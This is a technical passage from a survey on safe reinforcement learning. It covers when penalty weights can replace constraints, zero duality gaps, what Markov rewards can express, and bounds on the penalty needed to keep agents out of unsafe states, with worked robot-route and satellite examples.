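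The robot at the busy road earns 10 with 0.1 discounted collisions if it crosses at once, and 8.18 with none if it always waits for a clear road. With a limit of 0.05 on discounted collisions, the linear program's solution is to cross with probability 0.355 each time the robot finds the road busy. This earns 9.09, halfway between the rewards of the other two policies. Safe weights make the robot wait every time, so it earns 8.18.

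*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) cites Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* for the fact that constrained problems often have randomised solutions. The limit cuts through the polytope of occupancy measures, and the best remaining point is often partway along an edge that joins a deterministic policy over the limit to one under it. With m limits, an optimal corner of the linear program has at most m more nonzero entries than there are visited states, so the agent needs to randomise in at most m states.

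### What safe weights give up

With the four routes and a collision probability limit of 0.05, the best policy takes the shortcut on 37.5% of trips and the main road on the rest. Its collision probability is 0.375 × 0.10 + 0.625 × 0.02 = 0.05, and it earns 0.375 × 10 + 0.625 × 8 = 8.75. A policy that is optimal under safe weights earns at most 8, because every λ above 25 rules out the shortcut.

A limit of 0.01 lowers performance more. The back lane meets it exactly and earns 6, but no value of λ makes the back lane optimal. The safe weights are therefore those above 150, and the robot takes the detour for 5. A robot that may randomise can earn 6.5 within the limit, more than on the back lane or the detour, by splitting its trips evenly between the main road and the detour.

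| Collision limit | Best policy, randomising allowed | Best single route | Best that safe weights achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 6.5 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.02 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.05 | 8.75 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The loss in the last column has a simple formula. Let λ* be the threshold penalty, at which the best constrained policy ties with the policy that slightly larger penalties select. Call their rewards V* and V′, and let C′ be the expected cost of the second policy. The constrained policy uses up its whole limit d, so the tie means V* − λ*d = V′ − λ*C′, and therefore

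V* − V′ = λ*(d − C′).

The loss is the threshold penalty times the unused part of the limit. At a limit of 0.05 it is 25 × (0.05 − 0.02) = 0.75, and at 0.01 it is 150 × 0.01 = 1.5. Setting λ well above the threshold can increase the loss. With λ = 200, for example, the robot earns 5, although the 0.05 limit would have allowed 8.75.

If the limit equals the lowest cost that any policy can achieve, every safe policy uses the whole limit, and safe weights lose no reward relative to the best safe policy. The most important case is a limit of zero on a collision probability. *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints* (Zeitler, Miller and colleagues, 2024) restates a result of this kind for finite MDPs. If some policy stays inside a set of safe states with probability 1, there is an ordinary reward function whose optimal value equals the best reward among all such policies, and a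 deterministic policy attains it.

They also warn that this fails for rules that require the agent to reach something eventually. Suppose a robot earns 1 for each step it stays out, with γ = 0.9, and must eventually return to its charger. Staying out for n steps earns 10(1 − 0.9ⁿ), so each extra step earns more and there is no best safe policy. If the designer adds a bonus w for docking, the total becomes 10 + 0.9ⁿ(w − 10). For w above 10 the robot docks at once and earns nothing from its task, and for w below 10 it never docks. Safe weights therefore exist, but they lose the entire task reward, even though safe policies can earn a task reward arbitrarily close to 10. Zeitler and colleagues approach the optimum by following the most rewarding policy for a fixed number of steps and then switching to one that is sure to satisfy the rule. This requires the agent to count steps.

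*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) describes the same danger for rewards that include a bonus for staying in safe states. Large weights on the bonus can produce a policy that is safe because it does not achieve its goal.

### Zero duality gap

The threshold penalty also appears in the theory of constrained optimisation as the dual variable, the price per unit of cost. For each λ ≥ 0, define

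g(λ) = max over π of [ V(π) − λ(C(π) − d) ].

A policy that meets the limit has C(π) − d ≤ 0, so the second term can only help it. Hence g(λ) is at least as high as the reward of any safe policy, and every λ gives an upper bound on what the constrained problem can achieve. For the four routes with a limit of 0.05, the bound is

- 10 − 0.05λ for λ up to 25,
- 8 + 0.03λ for λ from 25 to 150,
- 5 + 0.05λ above 150.

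The upper bound is lowest at λ = 25, where it equals 8.75, which is also what the best constrained policy earns. The duality gap, the difference between the lowest upper bound and the true optimum, is therefore zero here.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the duality gap is zero if the rewards are bounded and some policy meets every limit with room to spare. The result is not obvious, because a policy's expected totals are not a concave function of its action probabilities. The proof takes two settings of the limits and a best policy for each. Some third policy has the average of their two occupancy measures, so it meets the average of the limits and earns the average of the rewards. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the limits, and by a classical theorem the gap is then zero. For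 the robot, the best reward rises by 150 per unit of allowed collision probability up to 0.02, then by 25 per unit up to 0.10, and then stays flat.

Paternain and colleagues conclude that weights and limits trace out the same trade-off curve, although the relation between a particular weight and limit is not simple. Every limit between 0.02 and 0.10 gives the robot the same weight λ, so nobody could tell from λ which limit the designer intended.

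The averaging argument relies on a single, known set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with uncertain transitions in which the gap is not zero. The gap closes when the range of possible transition probabilities shrinks to a single set.

### Why the right dual variable can return an unsafe policy

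Zero duality gap means that the optimal values agree, but it does not guarantee that a policy maximising the weighted reward solves the constrained problem. At λ = 25, the shortcut ties with the main road, so every mixture of the two maximises the weighted reward, but only the mixture with 37.5% shortcuts solves the constrained problem. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, in general, every solution of the constrained problem maximises the weighted reward at the optimal dual variable, though other policies may maximise it too.

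A weighted reward always has a deterministic optimal policy, so if the constrained problem has only randomised solutions, at least one other policy must tie with them under the weighted reward. With one limit, the solution lies on an edge between a policy under the limit and a policy over it. Both policies are optimal under the weighted reward, so the dual variable is weakly safe but not safe.

Their counterexample is a monitoring task in which an agent moves between a base and two regions, A and B. From the base it must go to A or B, and from either region it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. The agent solves the problem by choosing between its two available moves with equal probability in every state, which leads it to spend a third of its time in each place.

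The weighted reward is 1 for each step at the base, λ₁ for each step in A and λ₂ for each step in B. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, the most it can, which leaves too little time for A and B. If λ₁ and λ₂ differ and the larger is above 1, the agent goes to the region with the larger weight and never leaves. At λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, the optimal dual variable, every step gives the same reward, so every policy is optimal. The solution to the constrained problem is one of them, but maximizing the weighted reward doesn't distinguish it from the others.

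The remedy is to let the multipliers change while the agent runs, and to let the agent see them. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues add λ₁ and λ₂ to the state and train a policy that maximises the weighted reward for each value of the multipliers. During operation, after every stretch of steps, they update

λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + η(cᵢ − share of the stretch spent in region i)),

where cᵢ is the required share and η is a step size. When the agent has neglected A, λ₁ rises until it passes 1, the agent moves to A, and λ₁ starts to fall. The multiplier works as a memory of how far the agent has fallen behind. If some policy meets the requirements with room to spare, and each stretch gives an unbiased estimate of the policy's long-run averages, the agent's actual trajectory satisfies the requirements in the long run with probability one. Its average reward comes within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where B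 bounds how far a single step can deviate from its requirement.

On the four routes, this update would keep λ near 25, and the robot would take the shortcut whenever λ fell below that value. Over many trips, it would use the shortcut about 37.5% of the time. The designer no longer has to pick a weight, but has to keep the update running after training and accept a guarantee that covers only long-run averages. This is awkward for collisions, because λ rises only after they have happened.

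### Limits on every episode

A robot that takes the shortcut on 37.5% of its trips meets the risk limit of 0.05 on average, but anyone on the shortcut during one of those trips faces a risk of 0.10. Many safety requirements apply to each episode separately, and weighted sums handle such requirements badly.

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) gives the example of a taxi with three time steps left before it must recharge. It can serve three rides in neighbourhood A, two in neighbourhood B, or one in each, for totals of (3, 0), (0, 2) or (1, 1). Suppose the operator wants both neighbourhoods served every day. For (1, 1) to be optimal, the weights w₁ and w₂ must satisfy w₁ + w₂ ≥ 3w₁ and w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2w₂. The first inequality requires w₂ to be at least twice w₁ and the second requires w₂ to be no more than w₁, so no positive weights make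 (1, 1) optimal.

A constrained MDP does not solve this either. Choosing three rides in A on a third of days and two rides in B on the rest gives average totals of 1 and 1.33. These averages are better than (1, 1), but each day one of the two neighbourhoods gets no taxi.

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, trace the difference to the order of averaging and judging. One can average the totals over episodes and then judge the average, which lets clean episodes offset bad ones, or judge each episode and then average the judgements. Both orders give the same result for a weighted sum, so no choice of weights can favour an agent that commits one violation in every episode over an agent that commits ten in every tenth episode. In their survival game, agents trained on a weighted sum averaged 2.20 violations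 in their worst tenth of episodes. Agents that earned the same mean return but trained on a per-episode objective with a budget of one averaged 1.04.

Limits on risk have a similar problem. Suppose one route causes damage of 1 on 10% of trips and another causes damage of 10 on 1% of trips, with equal delivery rewards. Expected damage is 0.1 on both, so their expected total rewards are equal whatever the penalty weight on damage. A designer who limits the average damage in the worst 1% of trips to 5 accepts the first route and rejects the second. If a single step causes all the damage on a trip, an extra penalty for damage above 5 would make the second route worse. When damage builds up over many steps, a penalty based only on the current step cannot depend on whether the total has passed 5.

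Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that if γ is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step, rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, then one's total equals the other's times a positive constant, plus a constant. A designer who prefers a guaranteed total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0 would like to replace each trajectory's total with a concave function of it, such as its logarithm, but no Markov reward does that.

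### Which tasks a Markov reward can express

So far the reward terms were fixed and only the weights could change. In a more general case, the designer can assign any reward to each state and action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies this case for several definitions of a task, including a set of acceptable deterministic policies. In the strictest version, a reward expresses the task if all acceptable policies are optimal and all other policies are worse.

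They proved that some tasks have no such reward. In one of their examples, put in the robot's terms, the robot passes two junctions whatever it does and must turn left at exactly one of them. The expected rewards are x_L and x_R for turning left and right at the first junction, and y_L and y_R at the second. The two acceptable policies score x_L + y_R and x_R + y_L, and the two forbidden policies score x_L + y_L and x_R + y_R. The acceptable scores add up to the same total as the forbidden ones, so if both acceptable policies are optimal, both forbidden ones are too. Another example is the rule "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the designer accepts any of the four directions.

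Tasks that have no suitable reward are common, at least in small environments. Abel and colleagues sampled random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every configuration, some sets had no suitable reward. The share of tasks with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies differed more from each other. Their linear program finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists, in polynomial time.

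A suitable reward exists in more cases if the acceptable policies only have to be close to optimal and better than every forbidden one. Suppose an agent passes two junctions and must turn left at least once. Any reward that makes all three acceptable policies optimal also makes the policy that never turns left optimal. But a slightly higher reward for turning left at each junction makes all three better than the forbidden policy and keeps them close to optimal.

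Safe weights have to meet a weaker condition than either version, because every optimal policy must be acceptable but an acceptable policy does not have to be optimal. Rewarding left at the first junction and right at the second makes one acceptable policy the only optimum, so the robot follows the rule. Skalse and Abate note that a designer who can choose any reward can make any given deterministic policy optimal, provided the policy depends only on the current state. This makes the question, on this reading, "rather trivial". The designer would have to know the policy already to reward it.

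Two obstacles to safe weights remain. The first is the fixed list of reward terms. Rewarding the robot directly for using the back lane would make it do so, but no penalty on collisions will. The second is that sometimes no acceptable policy is both deterministic and based only on the current state, as in the monitoring task, the taxi example, and the coin flip between the market and the track. Then no Markov reward makes every optimal policy acceptable, because there is always an optimal policy of that form.

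Skalse and Abate prefer a stricter standard, in which the reward has to rank all policies as the designer does, because a learning algorithm rarely finds the optimal policy in a complex environment and so it matters how the reward ranks the others. They prove that a Markov reward can match a ranking based on several expected totals only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of those totals. So a Markov reward can't match a ranking based on a limit, except in trivial cases, such as when every policy meets the limit.

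The four routes show how a weighted score can fail to match the designer's ranking. With a limit of 0.05, the designer ranks the main road first, then the back lane, the detour and the shortcut. At λ = 60 the scores are 6.8, 5.4, 5 and 4, which match that order. But a robot that takes the shortcut on 40% of trips and the main road otherwise has a collision probability of 0.052, so the designer ranks this policy below the detour, yet its score of 5.68 beats the back lane's. A policy's place in the designer's ranking drops sharply as the shortcut's share passes 37.5%, whereas its weighted score changes gradually, so some policy just over the limit always scores too well.

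### What a larger state space recovers

The proof that no Markov reward yields a logarithm of the total covers all conceivable trajectories. Skalse and Abate point out that a Markov reward can apply any function to the total if the environment is shaped like a tree. Each state can then be reached in only one way, so the state determines its history. This suggests that adding to the state whatever the requirement depends on might be a general repair.

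For the taxi, Peng and colleagues show that the best action depends on the current state, the rewards collected so far and the time left. If the collected rewards and time left are added to the state, a taxi that has served one ride in A is in a different state from one that has served none, so it can leave for B. The number of possible reward totals can be very large, so their algorithm rounds them to a grid. The guarantee that the algorithm is near-optimal assumes that small changes in the totals cause small changes in the objective, which is not true with a hard limit.

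Once the state includes an episode's running totals, an ordinary reward can express any function u of the final totals. Singh and colleagues set the reward at each step to the change in u that the step causes. Without discounting, these rewards add up to u of the final totals because the intermediate values cancel.

A hard limit per episode works in the same way. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method by Sootla and colleagues that adds the remaining safety budget to the state and gives a reward of minus infinity once the agent has overspent. In a finite problem, a finite penalty is enough. The existence proof applies because overspending is a bad state in the larger MDP, and the probability of entering it must be zero. If some policy is certain to stay within budget, every sufficiently large penalty makes all optimal policies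 do so, and they earn the highest reward possible for a policy that is certain to stay within budget.

Rules about the order of events need only a little memory. A reward machine provides this memory with a small automaton that tracks which events have occurred, and it rewards the agent according to the automaton's current stage. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an environment in which reward machines and temporal logic can produce a ranking of policies that no Markov reward can. But temporal logic, which states rules such as "eventually reach the goal", can only sort policies into two classes when the policies and the environment are deterministic, so it cannot give three policies three different ranks.

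*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows when a reward can express a designer's preferences between probability distributions over histories. If the preferences satisfy the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, some reward expresses them, though it may depend on the whole history. A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom: adding the same first step to the start of two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor that is at most 1 and depends only on that step. A budget of one scrape per episode violates this axiom, because a scrape matters little in an otherwise clean episode but makes the episode unacceptable if there was an earlier one. Adding a count of scrapes to the state fixes this.

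A limit on an average violates one of the first four axioms, independence, which says that if A is better than B, then a lottery between A and C is better than the same lottery between B and C. With a limit of 0.05 on collision probability, the designer prefers the main road to the shortcut. Suppose the robot has to take the detour on 70% of its trips. Using the shortcut on the other trips gives a collision probability of 0.03 and a reward of 6.5, while using the main road gives 0.006 and 5.9. Both meet the limit, so the designer now prefers the shortcut. No reward ranks policies this way, however much history the state contains. This can be seen as a weakness of rewards or as a reason to doubt limits on averages, since they make the risk the robot may take on some trips depend on what it does on others.

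Some requirements concern what the agent could do, even if it never does it. Skalse and Abate's example is that the agent should always be able to return to its starting state. In any one environment, a Markov reward can express this by penalising the states from which return is impossible, but no single reward works in every environment. The safe-weights problem assumes that the designer has a model, so the designer can compute these states, but the resulting reward is valid only for that model.

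The other option is to keep the requirement out of the reward. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) considers a home care robot that earns reward for finishing its tasks quickly. Breakfast should follow the shower on most days, and medication should follow breakfast except on fasting days. The paper writes such norms as logical formulas with probabilities and improves the policy step by step while requiring it to satisfy them. This removes the need to find a weight for each norm, but the method is guaranteed only to reach a local optimum, which may be worse than the best policy that obeys the norms.

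## How large must the penalty for an unsafe state be?

In the existence proof for a single limit, a safe penalty comes from the largest ratio of extra reward to extra cost over all unsafe policies. A designer can't compute that ratio without solving the model in some way. In the most common case, though, the reward has one penalty, for entering an unsafe state, and the designer wants the agent to avoid unsafe states entirely. The range of the rewards, the discount factor, and how long an agent can delay an unavoidable failure then bound the ratio.

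### A bound from the time to failure

A car going too fast to stop for a pedestrian has not hit anybody yet, but it will, whatever the driver does. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call such a state irrecoverable. The penalty has to keep the agent out of these states as well as out of collisions, which is harder because the agent keeps collecting reward until it collides.

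Their bound rests on three assumptions:

- Transitions are deterministic.
- Unsafe states are absorbing. An agent that enters one stays there and receives −λ at every step for ever.
- After a fatal action, meaning one that leads to an unsafe or irrecoverable state, the agent reaches an unsafe state within H steps, whatever it does next. H counts the fatal action as the first step. (The paper starts counting one step later, in the irrecoverable state, so a horizon measured that way needs one more step.)

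All other rewards lie between r_min and r_max. Suppose the agent is in a state from which it can still stay safe for ever. If it takes a fatal action, it earns at most r_max for H steps and then −λ at every later step, for a total of at most

r_max(1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ) − λγᴴ/(1 − γ).

If it stays safe, it earns at least r_min at every step, for a total of at least r_min/(1 − γ). The fatal action is certainly worse if the first total is below the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and solving for λ gives

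λ > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

With such a λ, every optimal policy that starts in a safe state stays safe. The bound on λ is the ratio from the existence proof, with worst-case values in the numerator and denominator. The result also holds for infinitely many states and actions, where the existence proof does not work, because every unsafe policy here fails with certainty within a fixed time, whereas the robot that earned √p could always take a slightly smaller risk.

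With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 1/0.99ᴴ − 1:

| H | Weight of a failure H steps away (γᴴ) | Penalty per step, λ | The same penalty as a lump sum, λ/(1 − γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.11 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 1.7 | 173 |
| 500 | 0.0066 | 151 | 15,120 |

With γ = 0.99, a collision 500 steps away counts for less than a hundredth of its size when the agent chooses an action, so the penalty has to be proportionally larger. This makes the bound sensitive to details that seem unrelated to safety, such as how often the agent acts. If a car needs three seconds to stop and chooses an action ten times a second, H is about 30 and the bound is 0.35. If it chooses a hundred times a second and the designer leaves γ at 0.99, H is 300 and the bound is 19.4. Raising γ lowers the bound. At H = 500, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 lowers it from 151 to 0.65.

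The bound is often loose because it assumes that a doomed agent earns the maximum at every step and a safe one earns the minimum forever. If staying safe is always worth at least 0.5 per step, the same derivation gives λ > 0.5/γᴴ − 1. This threshold is negative at H = 10, so the agent needs no penalty, but it rises to 0.37 at H = 100 and 75 at H = 500.

A reward for staying alive works like the penalty. Suppose the agent earns a bonus b at every step before failure and nothing afterwards. Subtracting b from every step, including those after failure, doesn't change the ranking of policies, and it turns the bonus into a penalty of λ = b at each step after failure. Simulated walking tasks often include such a bonus, and Thomas and colleagues removed it from theirs so that the task reward would not already contain the safety objective.

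### Safe value functions

In *Safe Value Functions* (2021), Massiani, Heim and colleagues study the same problem with a one-off penalty p on failure. They start from the viability kernel, the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure for ever. They call a value function safe if all its optimal policies avoid failure from every state in the kernel and are optimal among the policies that do. Like the safe weight region, this definition places the requirement on every optimal policy.

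They assume that an agent outside the kernel fails within T steps, and they prove that a finite threshold p* exists above which the value function is safe. If r_max is the highest reward anywhere, r_min is the lowest reward for a step that stays in the kernel, and v is the lowest value that the best safe policy has in any state of the kernel, their formula becomes

p* = [ r_max(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (r_max − r_min)/γ − v ] / γᵀ.

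T is the number of steps left after the fatal action, so it equals H − 1. Replacing v by its worst possible value, r_min/(1 − γ), turns p* into the lump sum in the table plus r_max. The extra r_max appears because Massiani and colleagues subtract the penalty from the reward in the failure state, whereas Thomas and colleagues replace that reward with the penalty. The two bounds therefore differ mainly because v can be much higher than r_min/(1 − γ), which makes p* smaller. To use this smaller penalty, the designer has to know v.

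Increasing p beyond p* does not change the optimal policies inside the kernel, since an agent that never fails never incurs the penalty. This fits the earlier finding that a limit of zero does not reduce reward. The result does not hold for nonzero limits, because the best policy can tie with unsafe ones, as it did at λ = 25.

The threshold is zero, so any positive penalty is enough, when the reward gives the agent no incentive to leave the kernel. The simplest example is a reward of zero everywhere. Another is a reward given only for success at a state inside the kernel. More generally, Massiani and colleagues call rewards benign if they are positive inside the kernel and negative outside it. However, if the action that leaves the kernel itself earns a positive reward, the penalty must be large enough to offset it.

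Designers usually add denser rewards to help the agent learn, and these can raise the threshold a great deal. Massiani and colleagues computed it for a simplified satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range, with γ = 0.6:

- A reward of 1 at the target orbit, at rest, and 0 elsewhere needed only a positive penalty.
- A reward of 1 for being near the right height, at any speed, needed a penalty of 111. A satellite passing through that band too fast to recover still collects the reward.
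- A charge for high speed and for using the thruster needed a penalty of 136. Safe flight can be expensive under this reward, and crashing ends the expense.

In each of the last two cases, the rewards are of order 1 and the penalty is about a hundred times larger, largely because the discount factor is low. With γ = 0.6, a failure 10 steps away has a weight of 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006, about the same as a failure 500 steps away with γ = 0.99.

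A continuous-time example shows how the discount and the time to failure together affect the penalty threshold. A robot stands at the edge of a shelf. It loses 1 per second until it reaches the far end, and it gains 1 per second while it falls. Rewards t seconds away have weight e^(−t/τ), so τ measures how far ahead the robot looks. Massiani and colleagues derive the exact threshold, and their general formula gives the same value here. With a shelf of length 1, a speed of 0.2 and τ = 1, the threshold is 4.4 if the fall takes one second and 295 if it takes five. Increasing τ lowers the threshold only up to a point. For a one-second fall, the threshold drops from 59 at τ = 0.2 to 4.2 at τ = 1.5, then rises to 5.9 at τ = 100, because a larger τ also gives more weight to the reward lost while crossing the shelf.

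They conclude from this that the penalty should go on the earlier state when one bad state inevitably leads to another. If the episode ends when the robot leaves the shelf instead of when it hits the floor, the threshold at τ = 1 is about 1, however long the fall would have taken.

Both bounds need a fixed maximum time to failure, and smooth models in continuous time generally do not have one. In such a model, a pencil takes longer to fall the closer to upright it starts, with no upper limit. Massiani and colleagues regard this as a shortcoming of the models more than of real systems, and they suggest approximating the model with one in which failure comes quickly. They also concede that a designer often cannot compute p*, because it requires the kernel, v and T.

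### Charging earlier, or without a discount

The required penalty grows with H because the agent receives it only at the end. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, Zhang and Guo (2022) instead train a classifier to predict the probability that an action leads to an unsafe state, and subtract λ times this probability from the reward at every step. Assuming that the predicted risk rises linearly on the way to failure, they derive a lower bound on λ. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, a starting risk of 0 and a danger threshold of 0.5, the bound is 4.1 for a failure after 10 steps, 5.3 after 100 and 27 after 500. This bound grows far more slowly than the penalties in the table because the agent starts receiving penalties halfway to the failure.

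However, the proof compares only trajectories of the same length, so it doesn't account for the negative rewards an agent could avoid by failing early. It also assumes that safe trajectories receive no penalty, while a real classifier may predict some risk on them.

Removing the discount altogether removes H from the bound. Ni, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*, treat tasks with a deadline, no noise and γ = 1, in which an episode ends when the agents reach their target, break a safety constraint or run out of time. Reaching the target earns α, breaking the constraint costs λ, and the reward includes control effort such as fuel with a negative weight μ. Their sufficient conditions are

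λ > α and μ > −α/τ,

where τ is here the most fuel that a policy meeting all the constraints can need. The second condition ensures that reaching the target safely is worth more than zero, and the first ensures that reaching it while breaking the constraint is worth less. With α = 10 and τ = 50, any penalty above 10 works, provided that a unit of fuel costs less than 0.2, and the length of the episode does not matter.

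The theorem also requires the designer to drop any extra reward for approaching the target, which leaves the agent with little to learn from. Ni and colleagues therefore solve easier versions of the task first and reuse the resulting policies. They also estimate τ from the solution of one of these versions.

### When transitions are random

If chance can cause a failure, even the safest action may carry some risk, and a larger penalty lowers its score too. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to this case. They call an action irrecoverable if the probability of a violation is at least ρ even under the best later behaviour, and they assume such an action leads to a violation within H steps with probability at least q, where q is at most ρ. Their formula for the penalty then has qγᴴ − ρ in the denominator. This number is always negative, so dividing by it reverses the inequality they started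 from. If rewards are non-negative, no positive penalty satisfies that inequality. This happens because an action just below the risk threshold can fail almost as often as one just above it, and sooner. A bound for random transitions therefore needs a minimum gap between the risks of different policies.

In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) build such a gap into their bound. They consider undiscounted tasks in which every episode ends at a goal or in an unsafe state. They call a policy safe if it minimizes the probability of ending in an unsafe state from every starting state. Of the four routes, only the detour would qualify, as in the ethical embedding problem.

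Two properties of the environment determine the penalty. The diameter D is the longest expected time to the end of an episode, over all starting states and all policies that are sure to finish. For the controllability, take two different policies and find the starting state where their probabilities of ending safely differ most. The controllability C is the smallest such difference over all pairs of policies. If the task rewards lie between R_min and R_max, the Minmax penalty is

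min{ R_min, (R_min − R_max)·D/C },

and every optimal policy is safe if the reward for entering an unsafe state is below this number.

The formula again comes from a ratio of gain to added risk. Compared with the safest policy, a riskier one can gain at most (R_max − R_min)·D from the other rewards, and its probability of receiving the penalty is higher by at least C. The bound on the gain requires the range of rewards to include 0. For instance, if every step has a reward of −1, the formula gives −1, and a slightly larger penalty would not stop the agent from entering an unsafe state one step away to avoid a longer walk.

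In their example, an agent that receives a reward of −1 per step is two steps from the goal and one step from an unsafe state. Without randomness, D is 2 and C is 1, so the Minmax penalty is −2, which is the exact threshold. In other cases the formula can give a larger penalty than necessary, contrary to Nangue Tasse and colleagues' claim that it is exact in general and that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe whatever the task rewards are. If an agent can step either to a safe goal with reward 1 or into an unsafe state, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the formula gives −1, but the agent already chooses the goal when the unsafe state has reward 0. For the four routes, the same reasoning gives a penalty of (10 − 5)/0.01 = 500, since the risks of two routes can differ by as little as 0.01, but the robot takes the detour at any penalty above 150.

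The definition of controllability has a more serious problem. Two different routes to the goal that both avoid all danger have the same probability of ending safely, so C is 0 and the penalty is undefined. Most environments contain such a pair of routes. The proof requires only the gap in this probability between a safest policy and one that is not safest, so defining C as that gap would repair the formula.

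Since D and C are impractical to compute in a large environment, Nangue Tasse and colleagues estimate the penalty during learning. The agent tracks the lowest and highest rewards it has seen and the lowest and highest values its value function has assigned to the states it visits. Whenever it enters an unsafe state, its reward is the lowest value minus the highest value, or the lowest reward seen if that is smaller. This estimate sets C to 1. In a random environment, accidents lower the value estimates, which makes the penalty larger over time, but no theorem guarantees that it becomes large enough.

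They tested the method on a small grid with a lava cell and on simulated robots that drive to a goal past hazards. On the grid, the learned penalty grew as they made the agent's moves more random, as the theory predicts. In the harder of the two driving tasks, any contact with a hazard ended the episode. A standard learning algorithm failed far less often with the learned penalty than without it, and less often than two constrained methods with a cost limit of zero. Its returns were lower, and they describe its behaviour as very risk-averse. The method covers only unsafe states that end the episode, and it treats them all as equally bad.

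### Rewards and discounts for temporal logic goals

Some tasks combine a safety rule with a goal that has no end, such as "keep returning to one of the two camps and never fall into a hole". Temporal logic can express such tasks, and a standard construction turns them into an automaton that runs alongside the environment. The agent succeeds if the automaton passes through certain accepting states infinitely often. After a fall, the automaton can never reach those states again. The agent usually receives a small reward at each accepting state, so the penalty for a fall is the loss of all later rewards.

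*Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (Shao and Kwiatkowska, 2023) analyses a scheme in which each reward r is at most U. The scheme multiplies future rewards by 1 − r after a reward of r, and by γ after any other step. If γ were 1, a run with n rewards of r would have a return of 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. A run that meets the goal would have a return of 1, and a run that collects only a few rewards before a fall would have a return close to 0. The expected return would then be close to the probability of meeting the goal.

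This requires a small U, so that early payments followed by a fall do not add up to much. But a smaller U requires a γ closer to 1, so the designer has to choose the two together. Suppose a successful agent takes ten ordinary steps between payments. With payments of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, success is worth 0.54. Reducing the payments to 0.01 lowers this to 0.10, because the discount on the ordinary steps removes most of the value before the payments add up. Raising γ to 0.9999 brings it back to 0.91.

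Shao and Kwiatkowska prove that suitable values exist and propose explicit ones:

U = 1/A and γ = 1 − 1/(A·N + B),

where A is the expected number of accepting states on the way to failure, B is the expected number of other states before the agent reaches a region where success is certain, and N is the expected number of steps between accepting states once it is there. In one of their test environments, A and B are at most 10 and N is 1, which gives U = 0.1 and γ = 0.95.

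Taken literally, the rule for U can fail. Suppose one policy meets the goal with probability 0.5 and otherwise fails at once, while another passes ten accepting states and then always falls. The rule gives U = 0.1. With every payment at 0.1, the second policy is worth 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65 and beats the first. What the argument needs is that U times A stays below the gap between the best probability of success and the next best, and that γ is close enough to 1. As with controllability, the missing quantity is a gap between probabilities. (In their experiments the payments started small and grew with each accepting state, and payments like these would bring the second policy's total below 0.5.)

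For designers who know little about the environment, Shao and Kwiatkowska suggest replacing A and B with the number of states divided by the smallest transition probability. This ratio is not always an upper bound. An agent that has to win ten fair coin tosses in a row, and goes back to the start after each loss, visits the start 1,024 times on average, but the formula gives 22 (eleven states divided by 1/2). Shao (2025) notes in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* that earlier methods leave it unclear how to choose the parameters on which their guarantees depend.

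### What an oversized penalty does to learning

All these results give a minimum penalty, and in theory a larger penalty for certain failure does no harm. In practice, a larger penalty can slow learning. Thomas and colleagues trained four kinds of simulated robot with γ = 0.99 and predictions 10 steps ahead. Their algorithm, which recalculated the penalty from the rewards seen so far, achieved returns similar to or better than those of model-free methods, with a fraction of the violations. When they fixed the penalty by hand instead, larger values led to substantially fewer violations during training, but the agent took longer to learn the task.

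Nangue Tasse and colleagues found the same trade-off on their lava grid, where they varied the reward for entering the lava from −5 to 0. Small penalties led to unsafe policies, large ones slowed convergence, and the learned penalty fell between the two. Ni and colleagues cite earlier work in which excessive penalties caused numerical instability and worse performance.

The exception is the temporal logic scheme, where the cautious choice is a smaller reward. In a sensitivity test on one small environment, U = 0.5 or γ = 0.9 kept the agent from learning the best policy, while U = 0.01 or γ = 0.995 did no harm. The test changed one parameter at a time from the defaults of U = 0.1 and γ = 0.99.

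Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, since very large values can hamper exploration and make the numerical problem badly conditioned. The closed-form bounds do not give that value. For a failure 500 steps away, a designer who follows the table adds a lump-sum penalty of 15,120 to a task whose reward is at most 1 per step, and the learning algorithm has to estimate values on both scales. Ending the episode as soon as failure becomes unavoidable reduces H to 1 and the lump sum to about 1.

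## How are safe weights computed?

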